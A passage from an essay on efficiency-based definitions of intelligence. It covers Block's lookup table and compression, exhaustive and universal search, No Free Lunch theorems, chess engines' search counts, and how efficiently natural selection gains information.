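Levesque's emphasis on longer lists fits the distinction in computer science between polynomial and exponential growth. A method's resource use grows polynomially if it stays below some fixed power of the task's length n, such as n², and exponentially if each added unit of length multiplies it, as with 2^n. When n is 100, n² is 10,000 and 2^n is about 10^30.

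Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that this gap is useful in philosophy because it falls between two less helpful ones. The difference between n and 2n steps depends too much on details of technology, while the difference between finite and infinite is too crude to separate a lookup table from a brain, since both are finite.

Aaronson uses the lookup table against people who say that no computer could ever pass a Turing Test. If a conversation can last up to 10^20 bits, which is a generous limit, the number of possible conversations is finite. A table of suitable replies therefore exists mathematically, and a program could in principle use it. Anyone who still says that passing is impossible must make a claim about resources, for example that every program able to pass would be exponentially inefficient. In 2011 Aaronson saw no compelling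 evidence for this claim and little prospect of proving it. It now looks false in practice, since language models with around a trillion parameters hold long and sensible conversations.

Aaronson also considers a common reply to Searle, which holds that a giant table would not understand anything but could not exist anyway. According to this reply, a compact program that conversed equally well would need to represent abstract concepts, learn and reason, because nothing else could explain how it uses so little storage. If this is right, two programs that always give the same answers could differ in whether they have minds, and one would have a mind because its resources grow only polynomially. Aaronson says the idea flatters his "complexity-theoretic pride", but he is reluctant to take a position on it.

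Claims about how resource needs grow call for caution because they concern tasks of unlimited length, and people can converse only for a limited time. Aaronson doubts that it makes sense to extend the Turing Test to conversations of any length. If it doesn't, there may be no fact about how a person's needs grow as the conversation gets longer, which brings back the question in Block's dilemma of how long is long enough.

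### Is it enough that the table is conceivable?

Block answers arguments from physical limits by saying that his machine only has to be logically possible. He adds that it might even be physically possible, because if matter in some part of the universe is infinitely divisible, a store of any size could fit into a volume no bigger than a human head. Any law of nature the machine did break would be a law of physics, so the laws of human psychology could be the same in a world where it exists.

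Given this answer, his argument still works against definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's, because a definition must also hold in imaginary worlds with room for the table.

The logical possibility that a speaker is a lookup table does not make sensible conversation poor evidence of intelligence. Evidence concerns what is likely in the actual world, where Shieber has shown that no such table could last an hour. Block's appeal to logical possibility also fails against definitions based on efficiency, which give the table a low score in any world where it exists. A table of 10^750 replies that fitted inside a human head would still hold 10^750 replies. Measuring memory by physical volume would make it look efficient, which is a good reason to measure memory in bits.

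### Compression and intelligence density

David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed in 1998 adding a size requirement to the Turing Test. According to McDermott, a program would have to be reasonably small as well as converse well, so that it compresses information about the world, storing it in fewer bits by using its regularities. McDermott's model of Aunt Bertha does this by storing her husband's name only once. Block's table, which repeats the name in countless branches, would fail the requirement. Dowe and Hájek add compression as a separate condition, whereas Shieber thinks a long enough conversation already shows that the program is compact.

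Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns a similar idea into a score called intelligence density:

intelligence density = log₂ N / C

N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce in response to different inputs, and C is the system's description length in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one makes the other no easier to describe, so rewording an output adds little to N. The formula resembles optimization power divided by a resource, but N includes bad outputs as well as good ones, and Choi treats correctness as a separate question.

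His version of Blockhead stores a reply to every possible conversation of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, which makes 10,000^100 = 10^400 entries. Each reply is also 100 words long and takes about 1,300 bits, so C is roughly 10^403. The logarithm of N is also about 1,300, so the score is about 10^-400. The two figures of 1,300 cancel, leaving a score of 1/N, so the table scores lower the more conversations it covers.

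Multiplication shows the difference between storing answers and working them out. A table of single-digit products has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, or 700 bits in all, and scores about 0.009. A table up to 100 × 100 has 10,000 entries of 14 bits each, enough for the largest product, and scores about 0.0001. The method taught in school uses the small table plus about 100 bits of rules for carrying and splitting numbers into digits, or about 800 bits in all. For numbers with n digits, log₂ N is about 6.6n, so the method scores 6.6n/800. With single digits it scores slightly less than the small table, because the rules add bits without letting it solve more problems. With two digits it scores about 0.017, and with a thousand digits about 8.

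Choi says that a system "knows" a domain if C stays fixed while N grows without limit as the domain gets larger. The school method knows multiplication in this sense, but no table does. He relies on growth because the score itself can be misleading. A single logic gate, which turns two bits into one, scores 0.25 on his count, while a brain scores very low on any one task because its description is so long. He regards the brain's low score as a consequence of its ability to do many different things.

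The test gives an odd result for the adder, a circuit that adds two n-bit binary numbers. Doubling n roughly doubles the number of components, so C grows in proportion to n. Log₂ N is 2n, which grows at the same rate, so the score stays constant. Choi concludes that the circuit computes sums but doesn't know addition, while a program that adds numbers of any length does know it. He accepts this result and calls it a novel prediction. Yet the circuit and the program give identical answers for numbers that fit the circuit, and the circuit stores no list of sums. It applies the same rule as the program to each column, with a separate copy of the parts for each one.

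The verdict depends on Choi counting the program in C but not the working memory it uses, such as the paper on which a person writes digits and carries. Longer numbers need more paper, so if C included it, the program's total would also grow at least in proportion to n, and its score would level off as the circuit's does. The choice also affects how people score, because a person with a fixed brain can know multiplication only if someone else supplies unlimited paper. Block granted that people with unlimited memory could perhaps converse forever, but he pointed out that this separates memory from the rest of the mind, which a behaviourist cannot do. Choi can make that separation because his measure already depends on what is inside the system.

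His formula also leaves out running time, so a short program that finds the best chess move by trying every possible continuation can score well no matter how long it takes.

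## Is exhaustive search unintelligent even when it always finds the best answer?

A program that searches exhaustively may fit on a page but need longer than the age of the universe to try every candidate, whereas Block's lookup table is vast but answers in a few steps. If the search does finish, no other method can find a better answer.

### Perfect scores and their price

Exhaustive search always finds the best outcome, so with N candidates and no ties, its optimization power is log₂(N), the highest possible score. With 1,048,576 candidates, it scores 20 bits. A clever method that tests a hundred of them scores 19 if it settles on the second best and just under 17 if it settles on the tenth best. Other methods can equal exhaustive search but never beat it, which is why a comment on *Optimization* says that exhaustive search usually comes out best if the resources used are ignored.

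To see what the perfect score costs, suppose that only one of 2^k candidates will do, so that finding it takes k bits of optimization power. Someone who guesses at random succeeds with probability 1/2^k each time. Let E be the average number of trials they need. The first trial always counts as one, and if it fails, they are back where they started:

E = 1 + (1 − 1/2^k) × E

The solution is E = 2^k, so random guessing achieves k/2^k bits per trial. The table compares this with a searcher who learns, after each guess, which half of the remaining candidates holds the target.

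| Target | Average trials when guessing | Bits per trial | Time at a million trials a second | Steps when halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 2 × 10^-5 | 1 second | 20 |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 4 × 10^-11 | 13 days | 40 |

Doubling the number of bits doubles the work for the halving searcher and multiplies it by a million for the guesser.

Testing the candidates in order, without repeats, helps only a little. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average number of trials as (N + 1)/(n + 1) when n of the N candidates are targets. For one target among 1,048,576 candidates, that is about 524,000 trials, half as many as random guessing needs. Even this saving depends on recognizing the target. Someone looking for the best candidate usually can't tell that nothing better remains, so they have to test them all.

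The halving searcher does so well because of the feedback it gets. Learning that one candidate in a million is wrong rules out only that candidate and provides about 0.0000014 bits of information, while learning which half holds the target provides one bit. The comparison is unfair if only one searcher gets the better feedback. But if both get it, exhaustive search looks stupid, because it doesn't use the feedback and just continues down the list.

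### Structure

A searcher can do better than trying every candidate when the result of one trial gives information about others. A lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, and if it gives no sign until all four digits are right, a thief will need about 5,000 attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the correct digit, the thief can solve one dial at a time and needs at most 40. In the same way, a baker who finds that bread burns at 300 degrees doesn't need to test higher temperatures.

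A search can be far more efficient if it uses the structure of the problem. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 85,900 cities there are more than 10^386,000 possible trips, yet according to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, researchers have solved a problem of that size. By 2007 they had also found a trip through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Their methods rule out vast numbers of trips without testing each one.

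Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no searcher has an advantage on average over all possible problems. A problem, in their sense, is a rule f that gives every candidate a score. Let a and b be any two search methods, m the number of different candidates each one tests, and d the sequence of scores it sees. Then

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

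where each sum runs over every possible f. Since a method's success depends only on the scores it sees, a and b do equally well on average.

For example, if four candidates each score 0 or 1, there are 16 possible problems. Suppose the first candidate tested scores 1. Eight problems fit this result, and in four of them the second candidate also scores 1. The same is true of the third and fourth candidates, so it makes no difference which one is tested next. For the same reason, a method that always moves toward higher scores finds the highest no faster, on average, than one that always moves toward lower scores.

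The theorem implies that a method can beat enumeration on some problems only by doing worse on others, so an efficiency-based definition of intelligence has to specify which problems count.

The No Free Lunch theorems give every possible problem equal weight in their average, so they don't imply that exhaustive search is as good as any other method in practice. Almost all of these problems are lists of scores without any pattern. If there are a million candidates and each scores 0 or 1, fewer than one problem in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the full million-bit list. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) stresses that the theorems are not a recommendation to treat all problems as equally likely.

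Igel and Toussaint show that the result holds for a smaller set of equally likely problems exactly when shuffling any problem's scores among the candidates always produces a problem that is also in the set. With four candidates that score 0 or 1, only 31 of the 65,535 possible sets of problems meet this condition. With eight candidates, 511 of about 10^77 do. Limiting how sharply scores can change between neighbouring candidates is enough to break the condition, and most practical problems have such a limit. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) adds that the theorem's assumptions cannot hold for continuous problems, where some methods perform better on average.

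The theorem also doesn't cover running time, because it counts only the number of different candidates tested. It leaves out some of the most useful methods too. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound, which looks at the cost of partial solutions and discards every candidate that builds on a bad one. A thief who listens for clicks also tests partial solutions.

When a set of problems does have structure, some method has an advantage, but the theorem doesn't identify which one. Wolpert points out that a method does well only if it suits the problems it is used on, and he credits good travelling-salesman methods to thousands of person-years of research. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that the same counting argument applies to learning from past problems what structure to expect. Its example is an unknown rule that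 turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. The rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0, but 19^16 rules fit the evidence, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers.

Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that anyone who predicts better than chance must start with a bias that the data did not supply. They favour a bias toward short programs. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) build a similar bias into their measure of intelligence by giving more weight to environments that a short program can describe. They say this is why the no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to their measure. If Ebtekar and colleagues are right, an efficient searcher owes part of its success to assumptions that happen to fit the world.

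### Optimal methods that nobody can use

Some methods work on almost any problem, are provably close to the fastest possible, and can be described in a few paragraphs. If intelligence is efficiency, they might seem to be among the most intelligent programs known.

Suppose someone has two programs for a problem and doesn't know which is faster. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, suggests running both at half speed and stopping when one of them finds the answer, which takes at most twice as long as the faster program alone. Universal search, which the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973, extends this to all possible programs. A program that is l bits long gets a share of 1/2^l of the computing time, and the search checks every output until it finds a correct solution. If some program of length l solves the problem in time T, including the time for checking, universal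 search takes at most

2^l × T

The factor 2^l doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so universal search's running time grows no faster than the best program's. But 2^l is also the number of guesses it can take to find an l-bit target. Universal search is itself an exhaustive search, over programs instead of answers. If the best program is 100 bits long, about the length of a dozen characters of text, and runs for one second, the limit on universal search's running time is 2^100 seconds, or 4 × 10^22 years.

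Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, found a way to avoid this factor. His algorithm has three parts that run at the same time. The first goes through all possible proofs and picks out those showing that some program solves the problem within a certain time limit. The second calculates these limits for the input at hand, and the third runs the program with the lowest limit found so far. The total time is at most

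5t + ds + c

Here t is the time limit of any program that provably solves the problem, s is the time needed to calculate that limit, and d and c are constants that don't depend on the input. Hutter's example is multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers. The usual method takes about 2n³ steps, and the faster one he cites takes a multiple of n^2.81. If an undiscovered method takes only a multiple of n² log n steps, and a proof of its speed exists, Hutter's algorithm already comes within a factor of five of that method's running time on large enough grids.

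The drawback is the constant c, which is about 40 × 2^(L+1) for a proof of L bits, times a further factor that grows with L². Even for a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, c is about 10^303 steps without the further factor. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous".

Hutter had earlier applied similar ideas to agents that act in the world. His theoretical ideal, AIXI, considers every computable environment it might be in and every possible future, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000) describes a computable version, AIXItl, which outperforms any other agent limited to time t and space l but needs about t × 2^l time to do so. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* applies this to chess, where such an agent,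 given 2^l times as long, would play better than any brute-force program that takes time t.

An agent that matched or beat every other agent given the same amount of time would be far more impressive. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter calls building one the final goal, but suspects that no such agent exists. On the performance-only view, AIXI doesn't need to win equal-time comparisons, because it gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure by considering every possibility.

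Universal search and Hutter's algorithm are asymptotically efficient, meaning that they compare well with other methods once problems are large enough. Levesque and Shieber used the same kind of comparison against lookup tables when they asked how resource needs grow with the length of a task. But growth rates leave out constant factors, which can matter more for any problem that people actually face. A method whose steps grow exponentially can also be faster at practical sizes than one whose steps don't. For a problem of size 1,000, a method that takes 1.01^n steps needs about 21,000, while one that takes n^5 steps needs 10^15. The exponential method takes fewer steps until n is over 4,000. A person who solves a problem in an afternoon is more intelligent, in any ordinary sense, than a program that would take trillions of years, even if the program would be faster on problems too large to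 write down.

These methods also fail to learn. *The New AI*, a survey of such methods, notes that neither Levin's search nor Hutter's uses experience from earlier searches to reduce the constants in its running time. Given the same puzzle twice, universal search would take just as long the second time. Hutter credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first practical versions of universal search, which reuse parts of earlier solutions and train on easier problems first.

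### Charging for both length and time

Description length alone doesn't rule out exhaustive search either. Choi rates a chess engine as "knowing" chess because one fixed program can handle boards of any size. A program that tries every continuation also meets this condition.

Levin proposed a measure that charges for running time as well. The Kt complexity of an answer is the smallest value of

l + log₂(T)

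among all programs that produce it, where l is the program's length in bits and T is its running time. Legg and Hutter think this makes intuitive sense, because people wouldn't usually call a very short program simple if it took an enormous time to run. The C-Test, a set of puzzles by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, uses Kt to rate how hard each question is. Continuing the series a, d, g, j has a rating of 9, while continuing c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a rating of 14.

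Kt measures the complexity of answers, but the same sum of program length and the logarithm of running time can serve as a rough measure of whole systems. Block's tree of replies has a total of about 5 × 10^751 bits, almost all of it from storage, since the tree needs only 50 steps. An exhaustive chess program 10,000 bits long that had to examine 10^120 games, Claude Shannon's estimate of how many there are, would have a total of only about 10,400 bits, because the base-2 logarithm of 10^120 is about 399. A grandmaster's brain, at one bit for each of its 10^14 synapses, has a total of about 10^14 bits.

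By this measure, a search that could never finish is far more efficient than a grandmaster. The comparison is partly unfair because a brain does much more than play chess, but the result comes mainly from the logarithm. Doubling the running time adds only as much to Kt as making the program one bit longer. This suits Levin's purpose, since universal search takes twice as long to find a program that is one bit longer. Hutter points out that Kt is the logarithm of universal search's running time, apart from the time for checking. It therefore measures how hard an answer is to find from scratch. To rule out exhaustive search, an efficiency-based definition has to count running time itself rather than its logarithm, or limit the running time.

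### Chess players compared by positions searched

Chess allows a comparison between people and machines that search at very different speeds. These are approximate historical figures:

| Player | Year | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Garry Kasparov (IBM's estimate) | 1997 | 3 |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | 100–200 million |
| Stockfish | 2018 | 60 million |
| AlphaZero | 2018 | 60,000 |

In three minutes, Deep Blue could examine up to 36 billion positions and Kasparov about 540. A position has around 35 legal moves on average, so examining every move and every reply takes 1,225 positions. With only 540, Deep Blue could hardly have seen past its opponent's next turn, whereas Kasparov was world champion while examining about that many. A comparison that allows both players the same number of positions therefore strongly favours Kasparov, even though he lost the match.

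Deep Blue's search was not purely exhaustive, however. Looking ahead twelve turns, six for each side, would mean considering 35^12 lines of play, which would take more than 500 years at 200 million a second. Like most chess programs, Deep Blue used alpha-beta pruning to avoid most of this work. Once a program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it can skip the other replies to that move. In the best case, this leaves about 3.7 billion lines, which take less than 20 seconds, and the program still chooses a move as good as the one a full search would choose. Alpha-beta pruning is related to branch and bound, and it works because chess has structure.

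AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. In 2018 DeepMind reported a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, while examining about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish. But each position took far more arithmetic, because AlphaZero evaluated it with a large neural network running on specialized chips. AlphaZero was much more efficient per position, but the figures don't show that it used computation or energy more efficiently.

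In 2024, DeepMind researchers went further and built a chess player that doesn't look ahead at all. It is a 270-million-parameter transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, that scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score. In fast online games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, though its rating against other programs was only about 2300. It learned from some 15 billion move scores produced by Stockfish, which means much of its skill came from searches done before its first game.

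Strong chess programs still rely on search. Since 2020, Stockfish has used a small neural network to judge positions, and in the mid-2020s it was still among the strongest programs while examining many millions of positions a second. A program with better judgement needs less search to reach a given standard of play, but more search still improves its play.

Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a low score because it is narrow. They argue that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. This criticism would apply even if Deep Blue had examined only three positions a second.

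### When trying everything is sensible

Noughts and crosses has only 255,168 possible games. A short program can search them all in less than a second on an ordinary computer and show that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. An engineer who spent a week devising clever rules for the game would use far more resources and get the same result.

An efficiency-based definition ranks exhaustive search high at noughts and crosses and low at chess because chess takes far more computation, although the procedure is the same. Anyone who calls the chess version unintelligent because it only tries everything should say the same about the noughts and crosses version, so the amount of computation can't be their reason.

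Defenders of efficiency-based definitions can answer that intelligence lies in choosing a method that suits the problem. A person who has a computer try every game of noughts and crosses, because there are so few, would choose another method for chess. The program doesn't choose its method and would start an exhaustive search for chess too.

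## How efficient is natural selection, and is it intelligent?

Like exhaustive search, natural selection tries vast numbers of candidates without understanding any of them. But each new organism is a slightly altered copy of parents that survived, so the search builds on its successes. That makes it enormously better than random guessing, though by most measures still far slower than a human engineer.

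### How selection searches

The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection in 1970. Organisms must differ from one another, the differences must affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring must resemble their parents. Helpful traits then tend to become more common from one generation to the next. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) derives these conditions from a more general account of how random changes can add up.

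Evolution by natural selection involves no foresight. Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, and a harmful one usually disappears even if it would be useful when combined with a later one.

The feedback is also crude. How many offspring an organism leaves depends on thousands of genes and a good deal of luck, so its death gives little information about which gene was at fault. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, compares this to running a business and learning only whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions of decisions about staff, shops and advertising, and gets one bit of feedback on all of them. Across many companies, good decisions will on average be more common among the survivors, but many companies have to go bankrupt before this pattern can be detected.

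Measuring optimization power requires a ranking of outcomes, and for natural selection the obvious ranking is by reproductive success. But reproductive success doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. Yudkowsky points out in *Optimization* that one gene variant may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Male side-blotched lizards in California compete in this way. Orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated ones, blue-throated males guard their mates against yellow-throated ones, and yellow-throated males sneak past the orange ones to mate. The most common colour changes every few years, but the lizards don't get better at anything. In Yudkowsky's view, a process that goes round such a cycle isn't optimizing.

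### A phrase of 28 letters

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins used a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", to show the difference between selection and pure chance. The line has 28 characters, counting spaces. If each can be any of 26 capital letters or a space, the number of possible strings is

27^28 ≈ 1.2 × 10^40

Finding Dawkins's phrase among all possible strings of the same length takes about 133 bits of optimization power. Microbiologists estimate that bacteria and similar microbes produce about 10^30 new cells a year, or somewhat less than 10^40 in the history of life. Generating one random string of that length for each of those cells would give roughly an even chance, at best, of producing the phrase.

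Dawkins wrote a program that starts with a random string and makes many copies of it, with occasional errors. It keeps the copy most like a target phrase and repeats the process with that copy. In a run he published, it reached the phrase in 43 generations. If each generation had 100 copies, that would be 4,300 trials, or about 0.03 bits per trial, compared with about 10^-38 for random guessing.

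The copying has to be fairly accurate. As *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* notes, change needs variation, but too much variation stops it from being cumulative. Suppose a string has 27 correct letters. If each letter has a 5% chance of changing in each copy, about a quarter of the copies will keep all 27. If the chance is 50%, only about one copy in 130 million will.

Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, work out how much time a search saves by keeping its successes. Suppose a word has L letters from an alphabet of K. Someone who guesses the whole word afresh each time needs about K^L rounds. If they keep the correct letters and guess only the others again, the average number of rounds is about

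(ln L + 0.58) / ln(K/(K − 1)) + 0.5

For Dawkins's phrase, this is 104 rounds. Wilf and Ewens also consider a genome of 20,000 genes and suppose that each has a one-in-40 chance of improving in any round. Improving them all takes about 400 rounds, compared with about 10^32,000 if they all had to improve at once. This is a good answer to the argument that evolution has not had enough time, because that argument assumes that all the improvements must happen at once. But the model overstates the efficiency of natural selection, since nothing in nature shows which letters are correct.

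Dawkins warned that his example is misleading because the program compares each string with a distant target. Evolution has no such target, and selection depends only on whether an organism survives and reproduces now. The example's problem is also easy because each correct letter helps regardless of the others.

Genes often depend on one another. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) describes a standard model of a genome with five million sites, each holding one of four DNA letters. If the sites don't affect one another, a population that starts from a random genome will change about three quarters of the sites and reach the best possible genome. If every site affects every other, evolution stops after about 17 helpful mutations, because any further single change would reduce fitness. Real organisms lie somewhere between these extremes.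 Natural selection, like any other search, does well only on problems with the right structure.

The same model shows why it is hard to measure what selection has achieved. A common method is to count the sites where a change would be harmful and credit selection with two bits for each. In the case where evolution stops after 17 mutations, a change at any of the five million sites would be harmful. This method therefore gives 10 million bits, even though nearly all of the genome is still the random sequence it started with.

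### Slow spread and many deaths

Humans can't yet build a butterfly, as Yudkowsky admits, but evolution used vastly more time and material than engineers do. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he puts the total at 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments, though he doesn't explain the second number. If each cell counts as one experiment, the number is about 10^40, which would still be far more than engineers have ever run.

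His essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) gives a more detailed argument, using standard formulas from population genetics. Suppose that organisms with a certain mutation have 1 + s times as many offspring as others, in a population of N. If the mutation spreads to the whole population, it takes about

2 ln(N) / s generations

A mutation with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Most such mutations disappear before then, because chance can easily wipe out a mutation while only a few organisms carry it. The probability that one spreads is only about twice its advantage, or 6% in this case.

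A helpful mutation also has to occur before it can spread. In a population of a million, with one copying error per hundred million DNA letters, a particular error occurs about once in 100 generations. If each occurrence has a 6% chance of spreading, the average wait for a successful one is about 1,700 generations, and that mutation then takes about 900 more to spread. One small improvement therefore takes about 2,600 generations and 2.6 billion organisms, although many other improvements can be spreading at the same time.

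Natural selection has more difficulty with mutations that are useful only in combination. Suppose that mutation B gives a 5% advantage, but only to organisms that also have mutation A. While 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. B probably won't spread until A has become common for some other reason. A programmer, by contrast, can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

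The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1957 how many deaths it takes to replace one gene variant with a better one. In the simplest case, the cost is

−ln(p)

where p is the proportion of the population that has the better variant at the start, and the result is in multiples of the population size. If one organism in a million has it, the cost is about 13.8 times the population, spread over many generations. These are only the extra deaths, or failures to reproduce, that result from having the worse variant.

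*Fruit of Preterition*, a blog that explains such results using information theory, identifies this cost with the improbability of the variant, which makes it the same quantity as optimization power in different units. Making a one-in-a-million variant universal takes 20 bits, so a population gains about 1.4 bits for every number of deaths equal to its size. Haldane took 30 times the population size as a typical cost and assumed that selection could remove about a tenth of the population per generation, which gives one replacement every 300 generations. According to a review essay in Inference, he thought this cost was perhaps the main factor in the speed of evolution. But a single death can remove several inferior variants at once, so the costs of different genes don't simply add up.

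### Bits per generation

A related argument sets a limit on how much information a species can gain. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit that he first derived in 1995. If each pair of parents has N offspring on average, the species can gain at most about

log₂(N/2) bits per generation

If two parents have four offspring and two survive to replace them, this is 1 bit. If they have sixteen and two survive, it is 3 bits. Worden counts information that affects bodies or behaviour, so a species gains one bit if it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed.

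A limit of about one bit per generation is very tight. MacKay (2002), in *Why have sex?*, assumes 400,000 generations since the ancestors of humans separated from those of other apes, so selection could have contributed only 400,000 bits, or 50 kilobytes, to the difference between them. MacKay also notes that brains take in information much faster. Someone who memorizes a random ten-digit number gains about 33 bits.

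But MacKay found that sexual reproduction can raise the limit greatly. In his model, a genome has G sites, each in a good or a bad state, and an organism's fitness is its number of good sites. Each generation has twice as many children as parents, and the fitter half of the children survive.

Without sex, children differ from their parents only by mutation, and most mutations are harmful once the genome is better than random. Mutation provides the variation that selection acts on, but it also lowers the average fitness, and the population gains only about one bit per generation. With sex, each child takes every site from one parent or the other at random. The children's average fitness is the same as their parents', but the spread in their fitness is proportional to √G, where G is the number of sites. Keeping the fitter half therefore raises the average by a similar amount. For a genome of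 1,000 sites, MacKay's formulas give about 80 generations to reach perfection with sex and about 2,000 without it. For 100 million sites, the gain with sex could be around 10,000 bits per generation.

Worden objects that fitness isn't a sum like this. If several enzymes work in a chain and one of them fails, the whole chain fails, so their contributions multiply. This matters less than he suggests, because MacKay's model uses only the ranking of the children. As long as no contribution is zero, multiplying equal factors gives the same ranking as counting good sites. Worden's stronger point is that the effect of one change often depends on many others. A protein's shape, for instance, depends in a very complicated way on its whole sequence, and nobody could improve it by correcting letters independently.

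In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky combined the lower limit, one bit per generation, with the rate of copying errors and concluded that the useful part of the human genome must fit into 25 megabytes. His simulation to check this didn't give the expected result. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a species could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, as MacKay had derived for sexual species. Yudkowsky added a warning to his post advising readers not to cite the calculation, though he still thought that about one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution.

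Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) explain why the estimates differ so much in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They prove that the information gained per generation cannot exceed the population size multiplied by a measure of how much fitness varies, or twice that for sexual species. Selection can come close to this limit only if it acts weakly on each site. When selection is strong, much of its effect is on how quickly a variant spreads rather than on whether it eventually takes over. The early limits assumed that chance played no part in which variants spread, and they can be far too strict for large populations.

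For example, a population of 10,000 with modest differences in fitness could in theory gain 600 bits per generation, enough to fill a tenth of the human genome with useful information in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have undone earlier gains. Selection in such a population might achieve anything from 0.0001 to 0.06 bits per organism, so its efficiency is uncertain by a factor of several hundred even on a single measure.

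### Lenski's bacteria

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski began an evolution experiment with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population to a flask of fresh food, where it grows back to about 500 million cells in between six and seven generations. The flasks contain a little glucose and a lot of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present.

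After about 31,500 generations, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to eat citrate. By then it had produced more than two trillion cells. None of the other eleven had done so after more than 60,000 generations, although citrate was available throughout.

The bacteria already had a gene for bringing citrate into the cell, but it was switched off in the presence of oxygen. The final step was a simple copying error that placed a second copy of the gene next to a switch that was on. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported in 2008 that when they restarted evolution from frozen samples of the population, bacteria from later generations were more likely to evolve the ability again, which suggests that earlier mutations had made this more likely.

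The setting also affects how long this takes. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich reported that *E. coli* could evolve the same ability in fewer than 100 generations, sometimes as few as 12, when they left the bacteria for long periods with citrate as their main remaining food. In Lenski's flasks, a cell that was only slightly better at eating citrate got little benefit before the next transfer. The same species, with the same genes, can therefore look hundreds of times slower or faster at solving the same problem, depending on how much a partial solution helps it reproduce in its surroundings.

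### Learning how to vary

Natural selection can also improve the way it searches. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, another essay by Yudkowsky, gives sex, cells and DNA as examples. He describes natural selection as an accidental process that is far simpler than the cats it produces, and thinks such improvements are very rare. But MacKay's comparison of populations with and without sex shows that they can be powerful.

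Biologists call the ability to produce useful variation evolvability. In 2025, Michael Barnett, Lena Meister and Paul Rainey reported an experiment in which this ability evolved. They required lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch back and forth between two forms, and replaced lineages that failed with copies of ones that succeeded. One lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated up to 10,000 times as often as before, switching the bacteria between the two forms. The mutations were still random, but they had become much more common where they were likely to help.

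The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked in 2007 what evolution can achieve in a reasonable time. In his model, an organism is a rule that turns conditions into responses, such as which proteins to make when certain chemicals are present. An organism's fitness is how often its rule agrees with an ideal rule across the conditions it meets. Each generation tries a limited number of mutated rules and keeps one that does better, or one that does equally well if none is better. A type of rule is evolvable if this process can get close to the ideal without the number of generations or the population size growing exponentially with the size of the problem.

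Evolution in this model is a restricted form of learning. It uses only an overall score for each candidate, whereas other learners can use individual questions and their answers. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that rules can evolve exactly when a learner could discover them from approximate scores of this kind alone.

Parity rules show how much this restriction matters. Suppose there are 100 chemical signals, and the right response depends on whether an odd or even number of signals from a hidden group are present. If every combination of signals is equally common, any wrong guess about the group, however close, gives the right response exactly half the time. Selection therefore can't favor guesses that are closer to correct, and evolution has to search among about 2^100 possible groups. A learner who sees individual cases with their correct responses can treat each case as an equation and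 usually identify the group from little more than 100 cases.

Feldman's result also implies that evolution could in principle discover all of the many useful rules that can be learned from scores. However, he designed a suitable way for the rules to mutate, and his proof doesn't show that real organisms mutate that way.

In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry suggested how organisms might evolve to vary in more useful ways. Genes influence one another as an embryo develops. If two traits have often been useful together, selection may favour connections between genes that make the traits change together. Later mutations will then tend to produce that combination. Watson and Szathmáry compared this to a neural network that learns which features usually occur together and applies that to new examples.

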